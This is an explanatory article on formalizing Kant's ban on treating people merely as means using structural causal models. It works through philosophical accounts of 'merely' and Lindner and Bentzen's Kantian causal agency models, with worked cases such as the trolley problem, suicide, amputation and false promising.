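# Ethical decision procedures for AI agents built on formal causal models

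## Kant's rule and the language of causal models

An ethical decision procedure for an artificial agent is a test that the agent's program runs before the agent acts, to find which of its options a moral rule forbids. Some researchers build such tests on a causal model, which is a set of variables that describe a situation and equations for how the value of each depends on the others. Since about 2004, logicians, computer scientists and philosophers have used these models to define "means", "intention", "harm" and "responsibility" exactly, because people use these words loosely in everyday moral argument. The German philosopher Immanuel Kant (1724–1804) held that no one may treat a person merely as a means. Could a care robot or a self-driving car run a computable test that keeps it from treating people this way?

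In *Groundwork of the Metaphysics of Morals* (1785), Kant gave several formulations of one supreme principle, the categorical imperative, which binds all rational agents whatever they want. The formulation about means, known as the Formula of Humanity, requires each of us, in Thomas Abbott's translation, to "so act as to treat humanity", in ourselves or in anyone else, "in every case as an end withal, never as means only". "Humanity" here means a person's capacities to reason and to choose their own ends. Because the rule also covers how agents treat themselves, Kant could apply it first to suicide.

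The rule allows people to use one another in many ways. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Kant's Moral Philosophy* gives the example of a passenger who uses a taxi driver as transport. The passenger does not wrong the driver so long as the passenger acts in a way the driver could consent to, for instance by paying the agreed fare. The rule forbids using a person "merely" as a means, and philosophers disagree about what "merely" means.

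### Means and causes

"Means" is a causal notion. Shortly before stating the Formula, Kant defines the means as what makes possible the action whose effect is the end. The maxim, the agent's own principle of action, has a similar structure. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, it states what act the agent will perform, in what circumstance, and what end the act is meant to bring about. *A Formalization of Kant's Second Formulation of the Categorical Imperative* (Lindner and Bentzen, 2018) gives a closely related working definition, in which the means of an action are the actions and consequences that together cause its goal.

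In the taxi example, the passenger wants to reach the station, and on the way the car splashes a pedestrian. The passenger still arrives if we remove the splash from the story, but not if we remove the driving. So the driver's work is a means to the trip and the pedestrian's soaking is not, although the trip affects both people. A program that can reliably carry out such removals can distinguish means from by-products.

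Kant's requirement to treat people as ends is harder to express in a causal model than his ban on treating them merely as means. An end is ordinarily something an agent tries to bring about, and a model can list it among the outcomes. But according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, humanity is first of all an end that limits what people do, as self-preservation is. People do not set out to produce their self-preservation, but it keeps them from picking fights with mobsters. A causal model has no built-in way to represent such a limit, so anyone who formalizes "treated as an end" has to choose a substitute, and that choice is open to dispute in a way that the causal definition of a means is not.

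### Variables, equations and interventions

Lindner and Bentzen introduce their models with a lamp. An agent can press a switch; if the bulb is sound, the light goes on, and then the agent can read. Four variables describe this, each either true or false, and two equations connect them:

- lightOn := press and not bulbBroken
- canRead := lightOn

The variables *press* and *bulbBroken* have no equations because their values come from outside the model. *Press* is the action, and *bulbBroken* is a background condition. *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality* (Halpern 2015) uses more general terms. Variables whose values come from outside the model are exogenous, variables whose values come from equations are endogenous, and a full setting of the exogenous variables is a context. (Halpern makes the action endogenous and lets an exogenous variable determine it, but this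 difference does not affect what follows.) The outside values determine all the others. If the switch is pressed and the bulb is not broken, the first equation makes *lightOn* true and the second makes *canRead* true.

These structural equations run in only one direction. Halpern points out that if a model sets X to U + Y, it does not follow that Y is set to X − U, as it would in school algebra. For example, in a model where a broken bulb makes a room dark, darkening the room by other means would leave the bulb intact.

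Nearly all of this literature also excludes cycles, in which two variables each depend on the other, directly or through a chain, because equations with a cycle can have several solutions or none. If Ann and Ben will each come to dinner exactly when the other does, there are two solutions (both come or neither does), and the model doesn't determine which occurs. If Ann instead comes exactly when Ben stays away, while Ben still comes exactly when Ann does, there is no solution. Without cycles, the variables can be ordered so that each depends only on outside values and earlier variables. Computing them in that order gives exactly one outcome for every context. A modeller can still represent feedback by using separate variables for each moment.

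So far the model only predicts. Interventions make it causal. An intervention replaces a variable's equation with a chosen value, and the model is then solved again. Suppose the agent has pressed the switch and the bulb works, but an intervention sets *lightOn* to false, as if someone had cut the wire. Now *canRead* becomes false, while *press* stays true. *Causality Without Causal Models* (Halpern and Pass, 2025) states that only variables downstream of an intervention can change. This is how intervening differs from observing. Someone who walks into a dark room has reason to suspect a dead bulb or an untouched switch, whereas someone who cuts the wire learns nothing about either.

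Interventions give a precise meaning to counterfactual statements, which say what would have happened if something had been different. The notation [X ← x] φ means that φ holds when X is set to x. In the lamp model, [press ← false] not canRead is true, which means that the agent could not have read if it had not pressed.

From here it is one step to the definition of a cause that most of the ethical tests use. Lawyers ask whether a harm would have occurred but for the defendant's act. In Halpern's version, X = x is a but-for cause of φ in a given model and context if two conditions hold:

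1. X = x and φ are both actually the case.
2. There is some other value x′ for which [X ← x′] not φ is true.

Pressing the switch is a but-for cause of being able to read. Lindner and Bentzen's version of the definition also counts background conditions as causes, so the working bulb is a cause too. The definition does not rank causes by interest or fault. If the bulb is broken, pressing the switch is not a cause of being able to read, because that effect does not occur.

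The but-for test misses causes that have a backup, such as the first of two well-aimed rocks to reach a bottle. Definitions of "actual cause" extend the test to include such causes. Halpern proved that every but-for cause also counts as a cause under all three versions of the definition that grew out of his work with the computer scientist Judea Pearl. *Tracing Actual Causes with Counterfactual Witness Maps* (2026) still treats but-for causes as the special case in which nothing else is held fixed.

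### The trolley case, computed

A runaway trolley is heading for five people who cannot escape. An agent can pull a lever to divert it to a side track, where it will kill one man. *Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility* (Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner, 2018) models the case with three variables. A is 1 if the agent pulls the lever and 0 if not. O1 is 1 if the five die, and O2 is 1 if the one dies. The equations are O1 = 1 − A and O2 = A.

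The table works through every single intervention one can make on this model, starting from each of the two choices.

| Agent's choice | Intervention | The five | The one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pull (A = 1) | none | live | dies |
| Pull | O2 ← 0: the one survives | live | lives |
| Pull | O1 ← 1: the five die | die | dies |
| Do not pull (A = 0) | none | die | lives |
| Do not pull | O1 ← 0: the five survive | live | lives |
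| Do not pull | O2 ← 1: the one dies | die | dies |

Changing A itself switches between the first and fourth rows, so comparing those rows shows what each action causes. Pulling the lever is a but-for cause of the one man's death and of the five people's survival. Not pulling it is a but-for cause of the five deaths and of the one man's survival. The definition treats the two actions symmetrically and does not distinguish killing from letting die, which some readers will find objectionable. Anyone who thinks that distinction matters morally would have to add it, because it is not in the equations.

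The second row matters more for Kant's rule. In it, the agent pulls the lever, but the man on the side track survives by stipulation, perhaps because he jumps clear. The five still live because the trolley has left their track, so his death is not a but-for cause of their rescue. Lindner and Bentzen reach the same result with a separate survival variable for each of the six people. They conclude that the agent does not use the man as a means, at least on the reading of "means" that they consider closest to its ordinary meaning.

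Observation alone could not show whether the one man's death saves the five or merely accompanies their rescue. In the two runs that the equations allow without intervention, he dies exactly when they live, so a program that had only observed trolleys would find the two events perfectly correlated. Intervening on O2 distinguishes the two possibilities. If the track ran so that the man's body stopped the trolley, the same intervention would give the opposite answer.

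All of this depends on having the right model. Chockler and Halpern say in *Responsibility and Blame* (2004) that the equations for a problem are usually obvious but the choice of variables may not be. The trolley model has no variable for a shouted warning, so no calculation within it can show that a warning would have saved all six.

### Probabilities, utilities and the moment of choice

Unlike the agent at the lever, real agents seldom know exactly what their actions will do. Chockler and Halpern distinguish two kinds of uncertainty. A doctor may be uncertain about the context, such as whether the patient has high blood pressure, or about the equations, such as what side effects a drug has. A single probability distribution over pairs of a model and a context represents both. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner add a utility function, which assigns a number to every complete outcome according to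 how much the agent prefers it. They call the probabilities and utilities together the agent's epistemic state.

Suppose the agent gives probability 0.9 to the trolley model above and 0.1 to a model in which the lever has jammed, so that the five die and the one lives whatever the agent does. Each death has a utility of −1. To evaluate an action, the agent sets A to that action in each model, finds the outcome, and averages the utilities, weighted by probability. Pulling the lever has an expected utility of 0.9 × (−1) + 0.1 × (−5) = −1.4. Not pulling it gives −5 in both models, so an agent that maximizes expected utility pulls the lever.

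But this sum does not capture Kant's rule. Even if the man's body were what stopped the trolley, the death counts and scores would be the same. A utility function that depends only on who lives and who dies gives the same score whether or not a death served as the means, because that depends on how the outcome came about. The utilities still help to establish what an agent is aiming at, which must be known before anything can be called a means to it. Lindner and Bentzen instead have the modeller list the goals of each action and the people it affects, and they use no probabilities.

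The same definitions can be used to investigate an outcome afterwards and to evaluate a choice when it is made, and the two uses can give different verdicts. In the jammed-lever case, the agent leaves the lever alone, the five die, and an inspector then finds that the lever was stuck. An investigator looking back has a single model and a single context to consider. Setting A to 1 in that model leaves the five dead, so the agent's inaction was not a but-for cause of their deaths. Before the act, however, the agent thought it 90 per cent likely that five people would die if it did nothing and only one if it pulled the lever. Given that belief, inaction was a bad choice, even though the lever turned out to be stuck.

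Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner treat causation as purely retrospective, since it concerns what happened, and their measure of blameworthiness as prospective, since it rests on beliefs held before the act. They expect an autonomous agent to rely mainly on the prospective notions. They cite work by the psychologist Fiery Cushman, who found a similar distinction in how people judge acts. Judgements of how wrong an act is depend largely on the actor's state of mind, while judgements about punishment also depend on what the act caused. An agent can still use the but-for test in advance. For each model it considers possible, it sets its action variable to the option under review, treats the resulting world as actual, and looks for causes there.

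Kant's rule is meant for someone deciding what to do, so an agent should apply any test for it before acting. Lindner and Bentzen count a person as used only if the agent knowingly affects that person, so an agent whose model leaves out a bystander will pass the test however badly it treats the bystander. Chockler and Halpern offer a partial remedy in their discussion of a doctor whose patient dies of a side effect the doctor had never heard of. The doctor's degree of blame is zero relative to what the doctor actually believed, but high relative to what the doctor would have believed after reading the literature and taking the patient's blood pressure. They also mention the doctor's beliefs after the death as a possible standard, and note that different legal theories have treated each of the three as relevant. When choosing, an agent can calculate only with its actual beliefs. Its designers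 can require it to look for missing people and side effects first, but that requirement is an addition to the causal test.

### How the idea developed

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Models* traces causal modelling to the statistics of the 1920s, especially the work of the American biologist Sewall Wright. In 2001 Halpern and Pearl used structural equations to define when one particular event causes another. Three years later Chockler and Halpern extended that yes-or-no notion to degrees of responsibility and blame, but left intentions and alternative actions, and therefore most moral questions, to others. In *Prospects for a Kantian Machine* (2006), the philosopher Thomas Powers argued that rule-based ethics suits computers because rules are computationally tractable. He started from Kant's first formulation, which permits acting only on a maxim that one could will as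 a universal law. He considered three ways to compute it: plain deduction, a commonsense logic in which new information can overturn earlier conclusions, and a logic of belief revision. Lindner and Bentzen later observed that Powers provided neither a detailed formalization nor a program. Berreby, Bourgne and Ganascia (2015) wrote a logic program with a model of causality and tested it on the trolley problem and the doctrine of double effect, a principle that judges harmful side effects more leniently than harmful means. In 2018 Lindner and Bentzen combined Kant's Formula of Humanity with causal models in working code, apparently for the first time, as part of a Python library called HERA (Hybrid Ethical Reasoning Agent). Work on Kant's first formulation has continued separately, most recently in *Formalizing Kantian Ethics* (2026), which expresses it in modal logic, the logic of necessity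 and possibility.

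## What it means to treat someone merely as a means

Anyone who writes Kant's rule into a program has to decide what "merely" adds to "as a means". Philosophers have proposed several conditions, and the conditions disagree even about simple cases. These four bring out most of the differences:

- A passenger pays a taxi driver for a ride to the station.
- A borrower gets a loan by promising to repay it, with no intention of doing so. (This is Kant's own example.)
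- A gangster buys a cup of coffee and pays for it. He regards the seller much as he regards a vending machine, and he would rob her if it were worth the trouble.
- A man under fire steps behind a stranger, who has noticed nothing, so that the stranger's body will stop the bullet.

The gangster comes from lectures by the British philosopher Derek Parfit, *What We Could Rationally Will* (2002).

### Using someone, merely using them and acting wrongly

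Although "you used me" is usually a complaint in everyday speech, Samuel Kerstein gives "use" a neutral sense in *Treating Persons as Means*, his entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. Waiters use customers to earn tips, and customers use waiters to get a meal, without anyone objecting. He defines using another person as intentionally doing something to or with them in order to realize an end, while intending their presence or participation to help realize it. The second condition excludes cases like that of an usher who pushes a spectator aside to reach a child about to fall from a balcony. The usher acts on the spectator for the sake of an end, but does not intend the spectator's presence or participation to help, since the spectator is only in the way. A runner who enjoys a passing stranger's singing does not use the stranger either, because benefiting from someone is not enough.

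Whether an agent uses someone also depends on what the agent believes. In *How to Use Someone ‘Merely as a Means’*, Kleingeld (2020) imagines a woman at a music festival who sits down in the dark on what she takes to be a bag, but is actually a man who has drunk himself into a coma. Kleingeld argues that Kant's rule is about the agent's own reasoning, and in the woman's reasoning she is using a bag, even though an onlooker might say that she is using the man as a seat. Lindner and Bentzen's requirement that the agent knowingly affect the person has a similar result.

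Kant held that using another person merely as a means is always wrong, but not that every wrong act involves using someone this way. Someone who lets a stranger drown rather than get wet acts wrongly without using the stranger at all. Kant dealt with refusals to help under the other half of the Formula of Humanity, the demand to treat people as ends. A program that tests only for use "merely as a means" will therefore not classify the failure to rescue as wrong. Kleingeld attributes some of the confusion on this point to English translations, such as Abbott's, that have "treat" where Kant wrote "use".

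Some philosophers deny that it is always wrong to treat a person merely as a means. Suppose two muggers attack a man, who shoves one of them into the other and escapes. He uses the mugger without the mugger's consent, but few people would blame him. Kleingeld reports that Kerstein, unlike Kant, treats the ban as a strong moral reason that other moral reasons can outweigh. So a designer who doesn't accept Kant's absolute ban can't conclude that an action is forbidden just because a test classifies it as treating someone merely as a means.

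### Possible consent

Kant says that the lender "cannot possibly" agree to the way the borrower behaves towards him. Onora O'Neill and Christine Korsgaard build their accounts on this remark. As Kerstein states O'Neill's condition, an agent uses another person merely as a means if that person cannot consent to the use, and a person can consent only if he could prevent the use by refusing. Korsgaard (1986), in *The Right to Lie*, holds that a person can consent only if he knows what is going on and has some power over it.

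The taxi driver has both the knowledge and the power. The stranger in the line of fire has no idea what is happening, so the man behind him uses him merely as a means. The lender doesn't know that the promise is false. Korsgaard argues that even if he sees through the promise and hands over the money anyway, because he wants the borrower to have it, he has not accepted a false promise. He has either made a gift or pretended to accept a promise. The borrower's act depends on the lender's ignorance, so once the lender knows, a different act takes place.

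The gangster's case depends on what he would do if the seller refused. If he would try the next café, she can consent. If he would take the coffee by force, her agreement makes no difference to what he gets, and O'Neill's condition seems to imply that he uses her merely as a means, even though an observer would see an ordinary sale. His manners are irrelevant. In *Between Consenting Adults*, O'Neill (1985) rejects the idea that treating others as persons is a matter of tone, since an impersonal exchange with a salesperson can be proper and a charming seduction may not be.

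The condition seems to cover too much. A passer-by who resuscitates a collapsed jogger does nothing wrong, although the jogger cannot consent. Requiring that the agent caused the inability to consent would exclude this case, but it would also exclude a man who assaults a woman whom someone else has drugged. The condition also covers harmless deceptions, such as protecting a surprise party by lying to a sister-in-law who can't keep a secret. In Parfit's example, you ask me whether Grey committed a murder. I lie, because if you knew the truth you would be unable to hide it from Grey, and he would kill you too. You would have agreed to the lie if you could have, but asking you first would have defeated its purpose. Parfit thinks that only a "moral idiot" would consider the lie wrong for that reason.

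Korsgaard answers cases like Grey's by treating the condition as an ideal of human relations. She holds that morality sometimes permits or even requires what is wrong by that ideal. In Kant's example, a murderer comes to the door asking for his intended victim. Kant forbade lying even to him, but Korsgaard argues that we may lie, and that a person of good character will. Separate principles for dealing with evil could cover Grey's case in the same way, but not the party.

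Kleingeld objects that Korsgaard's version also covers too little. Suppose a surgeon kills a healthy man for his organs to save five patients. A radical altruist could agree to that operation, so nothing in the nature of the act makes consent impossible. Korsgaard could reply that the surgeon's act is taking organs by force, and nobody can take by force what another person freely gives. Both descriptions fit the same physical act, and the verdict depends on which one is used. A programmer chooses between them when naming an action variable "transplant" or "seize organs".

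### Sharing the end

Kant adds that the lender cannot "contain the end" of the borrower's action. This suggests that an agent uses another person merely as a means if that person cannot share the end for which the agent uses him. Whether the lender can share the borrower's end depends on which end is meant. Both may ultimately want to cure cancer, but the lender cannot share the end of the borrower's getting his money and never repaying it.

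"Cannot" has several possible senses. Kerstein begins with logical impossibility. Nobody can lend money while aiming never to get it back, because lending involves believing that the money will be repaid. This sense covers false promises but perhaps not muggings, because the victim might have been planning to give that mugger $100. Korsgaard means that the borrower's lie prevents the lender from choosing whether to contribute. Kerstein objects with a case in which lost hikers secretly follow a man down a mountain because they are too embarrassed to ask him the way. They prevent him from choosing whether to guide them, but they do not seem to wrong him. The definition could also require that he have a right to make the choice, but it would then depend on a theory of rights.

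A third reading uses no moral terms, which makes it the easiest to formalize. It counts a person as unable to share the agent's end if two things are true:

1. The person has an end of his own that he could not rationally pursue at the same time as the agent's.
2. He would not give that end up, even if he knew what the agent's success would bring about.

"Rationally" here means only that nobody should will an end while also willing something that rules out the means to it. The surgeon's victim wants to attend his daughter's wedding. He cannot pursue both that end and the surgeon's end of obtaining his heart and lungs. Because he will not give up the wedding, the surgeon uses him merely as a means.

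The taxi driver can want the passenger to reach the station, and the coffee seller can want the gangster to have his coffee. The lender cannot share the borrower's end because he needs the money for rent. The shield case is harder because the man's end could be described as "not being shot", which the stranger could share, or "that this person's body stops the bullet", which the stranger could not. Kerstein proposes looking at the proximate end, which is what the agent aims to bring about directly by using the person. In the transplant case, he takes this to be getting the organs rather than saving the patients. By analogy, the man's proximate end is for the stranger's body to stop the bullet, so he uses the stranger merely as a means.

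This reading has trouble with competitions. Suppose two tennis players are each determined to be the top player of the year. Neither can share the other's end of taking the title, and neither will give up her own. On this reading, each would use the other merely as a means even by playing a fair match.

Possible consent and end-sharing fail as tests in different cases. End-sharing fails for the tennis player, who agreed to play but cannot share her opponent's end, while possible consent fails for the sister-in-law, who cannot consent to the lie even though she can share its purpose. Kerstein's own account, in *How to Treat Persons* (2013), combines the two tests. In outline, an agent who uses another person uses them merely as a means if it is reasonable for the agent to believe that the person can neither consent to the use nor share the agent's proximate end.

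The combination gives the expected answers for the tennis match, the party, the jogger and the hikers. It also distinguishes two ways of using a stranger as a shield. When the man steps behind the stranger to avoid a bullet, the stranger has no chance to refuse and cannot share the man's end. If the man had only wanted to keep the sun out of his eyes, the stranger would still have had no chance to refuse, but he could easily have shared that end.

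The combined condition still misses some cases. Suppose a rich man offers to pay for the schooling of a poor woman's children if she becomes his personal slave. She understands the offer and is free to turn it down, so the condition does not apply, yet many people would say that he uses her merely as a means. Kerstein can answer that the condition is sufficient but not necessary, so someone who does not meet it may still use another person merely as a means. This is a fair defence of the definition, but it means that a program cannot conclude that an action is acceptable just because the condition does not apply.

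### Actual consent

A simpler test is whether the person actually consented. Robert Nozick took this view, writing that people may not be sacrificed or used for other ends "without their consent". The consent must be informed and free, or the lender's agreement would excuse the borrower. Even so, the test implies that the man who uses a stranger's shade treats the stranger merely as a means. It also appears to give the wrong result for an emergency doctor who enrols an unconscious patient in a study because only the experimental treatment can save the patient's life.

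Kleingeld disagrees with the proposal because she thinks the condition should concern the agent's reasoning. She imagines a genocidal dictator who selects prisoners for dangerous medical experiments. One prisoner, a convinced utilitarian, agrees because the results will benefit humanity. The dictator laughs at him and treats him like the rest. It would be odd to say that the dictator uses all the prisoners except him merely as a means. On Kleingeld's account, an agent uses another person merely as a means if and only if she uses him without making that use conditional, as a matter of moral principle, on his genuine consent to being used in this way for this end.

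An ordinary taxi passenger meets this requirement because she would not force the driver to take her. The false promiser and the man under fire do not meet it. Neither does the gangster buying coffee, who has the seller's consent but does not treat it as a condition of the purchase. Kleingeld responds to cases like the gangster's by separating the outward act from the reasoning behind it. The fair price that Kant's shopkeeper charges children is what duty requires, but his self-interested principle is not. Likewise, the gangster's payment is acceptable, but his reasoning about the seller is not.

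A computer program can check outward acts more easily than principles, and *Agents, Actions, and Mere Means* (Kleingeld, 2024) gives a rule that connects the two. An outward act is strictly forbidden if it can be performed only by using someone merely as a means. Taking organs from an unsuspecting patient is such an act, whatever the surgeon's motives, but buying coffee is not.

In the same reply to her critics, Kleingeld explains how an agent's beliefs about consent matter. A careful researcher does not use a volunteer merely as a means if, without the researcher knowing, the volunteer's twin gave consent in her place. A man who ignores visible signs that a woman does not want sex with him is not excused by his false belief that she consents, because that belief is his own fault. Kleingeld allows the doctor to presume that the emergency patient consents to life-saving treatment, unless there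 is evidence that he does not. She does not extend this presumption to the study. Researchers ordinarily ask for the patient's consent as soon as they can, and remove his data if he refuses. A similar presumption might cover the man's use of the stranger's shade, though the stranger is awake and the man could ask him.

### Attitude and readiness to bear costs

Parfit takes "merely" literally. He compares two scientists who experiment on animals. One uses whatever method gives the best data, however much it hurts. The other uses only painless methods, although she knows they work less well. Both use their animals as a means, but only the first treats them merely as a means. On Parfit's account, we do not treat a person merely as a means if a moral belief governs our treatment of them in some important way, or if we choose to bear some significant burden for their sake. The belief need not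 be true. Bandits once stopped his mother's boat on a Chinese river. Their principles allowed them to take only half of anyone's property, so they let her choose which of her two rings to keep. Parfit says they may have acted wrongly, but they did not treat her merely as a means.

The account depends on what the agent would do in other circumstances. Parfit imagines that a malfunctioning machine is about to kill you. You can save your life by causing a bystander, Blue, to lose a finger without her consent, but you will be paralysed unless she loses a second one. You think only saving a life could justify such an injury, so you accept the paralysis. You are not treating Blue merely as a means. If the threat of paralysis disappears before you act, you still cause her to lose one finger, but you no longer give up anything for her sake. Parfit argues that your treatment of Blue has not changed,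 because you would still have accepted paralysis to spare her the second injury.

By the same reasoning, the gangster treats the coffee seller merely as a means even while he pays her, since he would rob her if that suited him better. But buying the coffee is not wrong. Parfit concludes that Kant's ban applies to attitudes and not directly to acts. He supports this with another case, in which the gangster saves his own child's life by bruising a woman's leg. The act is permissible even though the gangster cares nothing for her.

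Parfit's account also gives surprising answers about who does not treat others merely as a means. Kerstein points out that a false promiser might drop his plan if it were likely to bankrupt the lender. On Parfit's account, he then seems not to treat the lender merely as a means, even though Kant used false promising to illustrate doing so. Much the same is true of a man who hides behind a stranger because he thinks the stranger is wearing a bulletproof vest, and who would otherwise have taken the bullet himself.

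Parfit considers a case in which a train is heading for five people, and the only way to stop it is to open a trapdoor and drop a woman, White, in front of it. He thinks White could rationally consent to this, since she would have sufficient reason to give her life for the five. On his view, an agent who treats people only in ways to which they could rationally consent acts under a serious moral limit, and so does not treat White merely as a means by dropping her, even if she refuses. Kerstein notes that one could say the same of the surgeon whose patient is begging for his life. Kleingeld adds that Kant never permits killing or theft on the ground that the victim could rationally have agreed.

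Parfit's best defence is that he does not say dropping White is right. If it is wrong, some other principle has to explain why. He suggests that it is wrong to harm people without their consent unless doing so is the only way to achieve a good aim and the harm is not too great in proportion to that aim. If he is right, a program choosing between acts should test for disproportionate harm, and "merely as a means" would serve only to assess the program's general policy towards people.

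### Profiting from the victim's presence

In *Actions, intentions, and consequences*, the American philosopher Warren Quinn (1989) argued that harming people by using them is especially bad because it involves an offensive presumption that they are available for one's purposes. He was defending a version of the doctrine of double effect, and he distinguished between two ways of deliberately harming someone. In opportunistic harm, the agent benefits from the victim's presence. In eliminative harm, the agent gets rid of a victim who is a threat or an obstacle.

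We can tell opportunistic harm from eliminative harm by imagining the victim absent. Without the stranger, the man under fire would lose his cover, so the harm is opportunistic. Without the attacker, a person who kills in self-defence would have been at least as safe, so that harm is eliminative. The borrower needs the lender and harms him opportunistically. The passenger and the gangster also benefit from other people's presence, but they harm nobody, so the distinction doesn't apply to them. *Striking and the Means Principle* (Christensen, 2025) examines a less obvious case, in which strikers are accused of using harm to innocent third parties to further their own ends.

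Philosophers dispute how much the distinction can justify. Jonathan Quong used it to explain why people may kill innocent threats but not bystanders, but *On Killing Threats as a Means* (2015) argues that the distinction is not enough to explain this. Quinn himself claims only that harmful use is harder to justify than other harm, and he allows that other considerations may settle whether a given act is permissible.

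### What each account needs to know

A formal test can use only the information its model represents. Lindner and Bentzen's models contain causal paths, goals and a list of who is affected. This is much of the information needed to apply Quinn's distinction, but the other accounts require more.

| Account | Causal path | Goal | Beliefs | Consent | If things changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Possible consent | how the person contributes | what the agent uses the person for | what the person knows | whether refusal is possible | what the agent would do after a refusal |
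| End-sharing | how the agent's success affects the person's ends | the agent's proximate end and the person's own ends | none beyond those involved in use | not needed | which ends the person would give up |
| Kerstein's combination | both of the above | both of the above | what the agent can reasonably believe | whether refusal is possible | both of the above |
| Kleingeld's actual consent | how the agent thinks the person contributes | the end the person agrees to serve | what the agent believes, and whether an error is the agent's fault | genuine consent to this use for this end | whether the agent would stop without consent, and why |
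| Parfit's attitude account | how the person contributes | the agent's aims | the agent's moral beliefs | not needed | what the agent would give up to spare the person |
| Quinn's distinction | how the harm comes about | what the agent gains | what the agent intends | needed only to justify the harm | whether the agent would lose if the victim were absent |

The last column is easier to fill in for a program than for a person. Nobody can rerun the gangster's morning with more money in the till, but an engineer can run a program's decision rule on many altered situations and see whether it stops when someone refuses. It is much harder to tell whether the program stops on moral principle, as Kleingeld requires, or because overriding a refusal happened to work against its other goals in the situations the engineer tried.

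## A formal test of whether an action uses a person

To use Lindner and Bentzen's test, a modeller writes down the actions open to the agent, what each action would cause, its goal, and who gains or loses by it. A program then determines whom an action uses and whether the action is also meant to benefit them.

### The parts of the model

Lindner and Bentzen call such a description a Kantian causal agency model. It has eight parts:

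- A: the actions open to the agent
- B: the background conditions
- C: the possible consequences
- F: the structural equations, one for each consequence
- G: a goal set for each action
- P: the moral patients, who include the agent
- K: the affects relation, a list of entries such as "this consequence affects Alice positively"
- W: the situations to consider, each of which fixes the background conditions and makes exactly one action true

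Every variable is either true or false. The actions, conditions, consequences and equations form an ordinary causal model, whose equations can be tested by experiment. The program takes the goals, the patients and the effects on those patients as given. Each entry in the affects relation records whether an effect is positive or negative but not how large it is, so a scratch and a death are both recorded as negative.

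The affects relation replaced the numerical scores used in *The HERA Approach To Morally Competent Robots* (Lindner, Bentzen and Nebel, 2017). The scores measured how good or bad each action and consequence was, but did not record whom it was good or bad for. A test of Kant's rule needs that information because the rule protects each person separately.

### Means, ends and the rule

"Cause" means but-for cause throughout, so the test misses causes that have a backup. An action treats a patient as an end if two conditions hold:

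1. At least one goal of the action affects the patient positively.
2. No goal of the action affects the patient negatively.

Lindner and Bentzen give two definitions of treating someone as a means. Under Reading 1, an action treats a patient as a means if there is some event, either the action itself or a consequence, for which all of these are true:

1. The action causes the event.
2. The event affects the patient, whether positively or negatively.
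3. The event causes one of the action's goals.

Reading 2 drops the last condition, so it counts a patient as a means if the action causes anything that affects them. An action that treats someone as a means under Reading 1 therefore also does so under Reading 2, but not the other way round.

Under either reading, an action is permissible if and only if it treats as an end everyone it treats as a means. Formally, Means(p) → End(p) must hold for every patient p. Lindner and Bentzen let the modeller choose the reading that suits the application.

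The but-for definition makes every event that occurs a cause of itself, since setting an event to false makes it false. On Reading 1, the event that affects the patient can therefore be the action itself or the goal. Suppose a man kills Carl simply because he wants Carl dead. The death affects Carl and, because it is the goal, trivially causes the goal. The model therefore counts the killer as treating Carl as a means, although in everyday speech he is not using Carl for anything. The goal also harms Carl, so the killer does not treat him as an end, and the rule forbids the killing. Lindner and Bentzen want this result, since they name an end that harms someone as one of the two main reasons why an action can fail the test.

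### Suicide and amputation

Bob is in great pain and wants to kill himself. Lindner and Bentzen model the case like this:

- Equation: dead := suicide
- Goal: dead
- Effects: *suicide* affects Bob positively

The suicide affects Bob, and it causes the goal because setting *suicide* to false makes *dead* false. Bob therefore treats himself as a means under both readings. The only goal is *dead*, and the affects relation lists no effect of being dead on Bob. No goal benefits him, so he does not treat himself as an end, and the rule forbids the suicide.

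In the amputation case, Bob has a leg removed in order to survive:

- Equation: survives := amputate
- Goal: survives
- Effects: *amputate* affects Bob negatively; *survives* affects Bob positively

Bob again treats himself as a means, but this time the goal benefits him. The rule therefore permits the amputation even though it hurts him, because whether an effect is good or bad for a person matters only when that effect is a goal.

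Apart from the names, the two models have the same equation and the same kind of goal. The verdicts differ only because of an entry for how the goal affects Bob. Changing the entries in the suicide model shows how much the verdict depends on them.

| Effects on Bob in the suicide model | Means? | End? | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| *suicide* positive (the published model) | yes | no | forbidden |
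| *suicide* negative | yes | no | forbidden |
| *suicide* positive, *dead* positive | yes | yes | permitted |
| no entries | no | no | permitted |

Lindner and Bentzen leave out any benefit to Bob from being dead because death destroys him, and nothing can benefit someone who no longer exists. People who think death can be good for a person in unbearable pain would add that benefit to the model, and the program would then permit the suicide, but we can't use the equations to decide which view is right.

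The choice of goal is also open to dispute. In the *Groundwork*, Kant describes a man who kills himself to escape his troubles as using himself to secure a tolerable condition for as long as he lives. On this description, the man's goal is the tolerable condition, not death. Such a condition is surely good for Bob, so if a modeller made it the goal, the rule would permit the suicide, contrary to Kant's conclusion. The amputation verdict also has less support in Kant than Lindner and Bentzen suggest. They write that Kant would allow amputation, but in the *Groundwork* he only mentions it as a question that requires refining his principle, and he leaves it for another occasion.

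### Flowers, false promises and taxis

In another case, Bob gives Alice flowers because Celia will be happy when she sees how pleased Alice is.

- Equations: aliceHappy := giveFlowers; celiaHappy := aliceHappy
- Goal: celiaHappy
- Effects: *aliceHappy* affects Alice positively; *celiaHappy* affects Celia positively

Giving the flowers affects Alice by making her happy. If an intervention sets *aliceHappy* to false, *celiaHappy* also becomes false, so Alice's happiness causes the goal. Bob therefore treats Alice as a means under both readings. He does not treat her as an end, because his only goal benefits Celia. The rule forbids the gift even though it leaves everyone better off. Lindner and Bentzen point out that neither utilitarianism nor the doctrine of double effect would forbid it.

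If the modeller adds *aliceHappy* to the goal set, the rule permits the gift, even though Bob's action and its results are the same. Nothing else in the model shows whether Bob actually has this goal.

In the false promise case, Bob borrows $100 from Alice, intending never to pay it back.

- Equation: bobKeepsMoney := borrow
- Goal: bobKeepsMoney
- Effects: *borrow* and *bobKeepsMoney* each affect Bob positively and Alice negatively

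The borrowing affects Alice and brings about Bob's goal, so Bob treats her as a means. His only goal harms her, so he fails both conditions for treating her as an end, and the rule forbids the borrowing. Kant reaches the same verdict, but his reason is that the lender cannot agree to what the borrower is doing. The model contains no promise or false belief, so it would be the same if Bob had picked Alice's pocket, with "borrow" changed to "steal". An honest borrower would pass the test if repaying Alice were one of his goals and listed as good for her, which seems a fair description of honest borrowing.

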